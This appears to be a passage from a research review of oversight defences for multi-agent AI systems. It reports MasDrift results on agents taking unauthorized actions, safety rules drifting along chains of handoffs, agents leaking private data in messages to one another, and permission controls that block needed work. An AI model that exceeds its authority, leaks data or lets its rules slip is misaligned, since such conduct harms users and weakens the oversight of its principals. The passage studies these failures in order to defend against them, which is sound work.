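The system checks a worker's calls against *Pₖ*, using the same scoring. The table shows the results across all peer networks and supervisor trees. Each cell gives the figures for no defence, Source and Chain, in that order.

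| Team | Unauthorized actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5% / 5.1% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 94.7% / 87.5% |
| Qwen | 8.6% / 3.1% / 0.0% | 94.9% / 93.0% / 65.6% |
| Nano | 5.2% / 2.0% / 0.0% | 90.1% / 91.2% / 85.1% |
| Gemini | 7.2% / 5.2% / 0.2% | 84.5% / 80.4% / 73.1% |
| Sol | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% / 2.0% / 0.0% | 94.2% / 89.7% / 57.9% |

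Chain almost eliminated unauthorized actions, but it also blocked between 7% and 55% of the calls that the tasks required. Source blocked at most 3.5% of those calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points on average. It also increased token use by 7% to 19%, compared with 16% to 42% for Chain.

Chain blocks required work because a supervisor has to guess in advance which permissions a worker will need. Suppose it asks a worker to check the purchase orders and disables every other tool. The worker finds that an order and an invoice disagree, and needs the delivery records to see what arrived. The user's request allows this, but the worker can't turn the delivery records tool back on because permissions can only get narrower. The model that narrows them isn't given the original request, so it can't check whether it is removing something the user asked for.

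The problem arises when a handoff narrows the rules. If every handoff copied them unchanged, *Pₖ* would equal *P₀* and Chain would reach the same verdicts as Source. A designer could therefore pass the rules along with the task and narrow them only when there is a clear reason to.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends giving each agent only the permissions its subtask requires, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't use the authority of the whole system. MasDrift has no attackers, so it measures the drawbacks of narrowing permissions but not this protection, the main benefit.

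Darapaneni and colleagues estimate that benefit with another invented example. Suppose an agent asks for more authority than it should have at 8% of handoffs. If nothing stops these requests, 48.7% of tasks end with an unauthorized action after eight handoffs. Refusing 95% of the requests reduces this to 3.2%, and adding a check before the final action that catches 90% of the rest reduces it to 0.3%. The calculation omits legitimate work that the controls block, which was Chain's largest drawback in MasDrift.

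### What happens when every request for approval gets a yes

Source's results might be better in practice, because the experiment had no user and a program automatically gave approval whenever the system needed it. Most of the unauthorized actions that remained under Source were ones the system had stopped to ask about.

Xu and colleagues therefore went back through the recorded runs and changed every approval to a refusal. Unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less for every team. Completion fell by at most 1.1 points for five of the six teams and by 5.8 points for Sol, whose requests for approval more often concerned required work. The agents couldn't change their plans after a refusal, so a live system might complete more.

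A real user would approve some requests and refuse others. To keep people from approving everything automatically, Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine, low-risk work continue uninterrupted and asking for a justification or a human decision when an action is more uncertain or important.

Source may also have worked partly by reminding the agents of the rules, since Xu and colleagues added information about the policy to the agents' prompts in the defended runs. With Sol, constraint loss fell from 44.7% to 1.1%, which blocking calls at the last moment wouldn't achieve by itself. A test with the added text but no blocking would show how much of the benefit comes from the reminder, which is simpler to build than blocking.

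### Keeping rules outside the conversation

MasDrift puts into practice an argument that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They use "constraint drift" for cases in which a safety rule still appears somewhere in a system but no longer controls what the agents do. To remain in force, a rule must be available when an agent acts, apply to the authority the agent is using, and be specific enough to check against the action's effects. The system must also keep a record that lets someone reconstruct why it allowed the action.

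MasDrift proposes storing important rules separately from the agents' messages and checking them before any critical action. Each rule has a scope, an expiry date and a version number. If the user changes a rule, an agent with the old version can't take a critical action until it has the new one. This could stop a browsing agent from acting on an old instruction after a user lowers a hotel budget or withdraws permission to book. The user's limits never change during a MasDrift task, so this hasn't been tested there.

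Li and colleagues tested a small part of the idea on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a collection of privacy tests for teams of agents. Filtering only the final answer reduced leaks in that answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but private information still appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. Checking each message as well reduced that to 3.3%. They edited old recordings, so the agents never had to continue working without the information the checks removed. They also did not test delegation of authority.

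A second test had a result much like Chain's. The strictest policy prevented every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A policy that distinguished between individual pieces of information kept everything permitted, but forbidden disclosures occurred in 1.7% of runs.

Li and colleagues agree that many of a user's wishes are too vague to turn into rules, and propose formal rules only where a limit determines whether an agent may take a critical action. "Don't book yet" qualifies because a system can check whether a booking is about to happen. The chat agent still has to explain or ask about a word like "quiet", which is too vague for a rule.

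Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that people follow without questioning them. An AI agent may similarly carry out any instruction that doesn't break one of its built-in rules. In a long chain of agents, each one can then pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. The researchers want agents to notice when an apparently harmless instruction is ambiguous in context, and to challenge it or ask a person.

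This would have helped with the immunization record, where two workers received an empty message and filled in the rest themselves. But an agent can notice only what it can learn from its context, so "Send the record to the school" seems clear to a worker that doesn't know a nurse has to review it first. Tomašev and colleagues also propose fixed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens afterward or stop and get new authority from the user. A stop before any irreversible action would protect the user even when the instruction seemed clear. They do not test either proposal.

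### One click can mean many things in a browser

Source is easier to apply to MasDrift's tools than it would be on the web. MasDrift has separate tools for issuing a payment and drafting a payment batch, so the system can give them different rules. A browsing agent uses the same click action for both reading and booking, so a single rule for clicking can't allow one and block the other.

The system would instead have to work out from the page what each click would do. A button labeled "Confirm reservation" is easy to judge, but "Continue" might lead to another form or complete the booking. If the system asked about every unclear button, it would soon make the excessive approval requests that annoyed participants in the Magentic-UI study. If it guessed, it could make the same mistake as the browsing agent.

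A designer could avoid some difficult cases by withholding what the browsing agent needs for actions that require the user's approval. Without the user's card details, the agent can't complete most purchases, however it interprets its instructions. It could still reserve a hotel room that the guest pays for on arrival, but it would need the user's name and email address, which the chat agent could withhold until the user approves the booking.

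The system that writes the rules would also need the whole conversation, including any messages already cut from the chat agent's context. Each MasDrift task states its limits in a single request, but in a chat the user may forbid booking long before making the hotel request.
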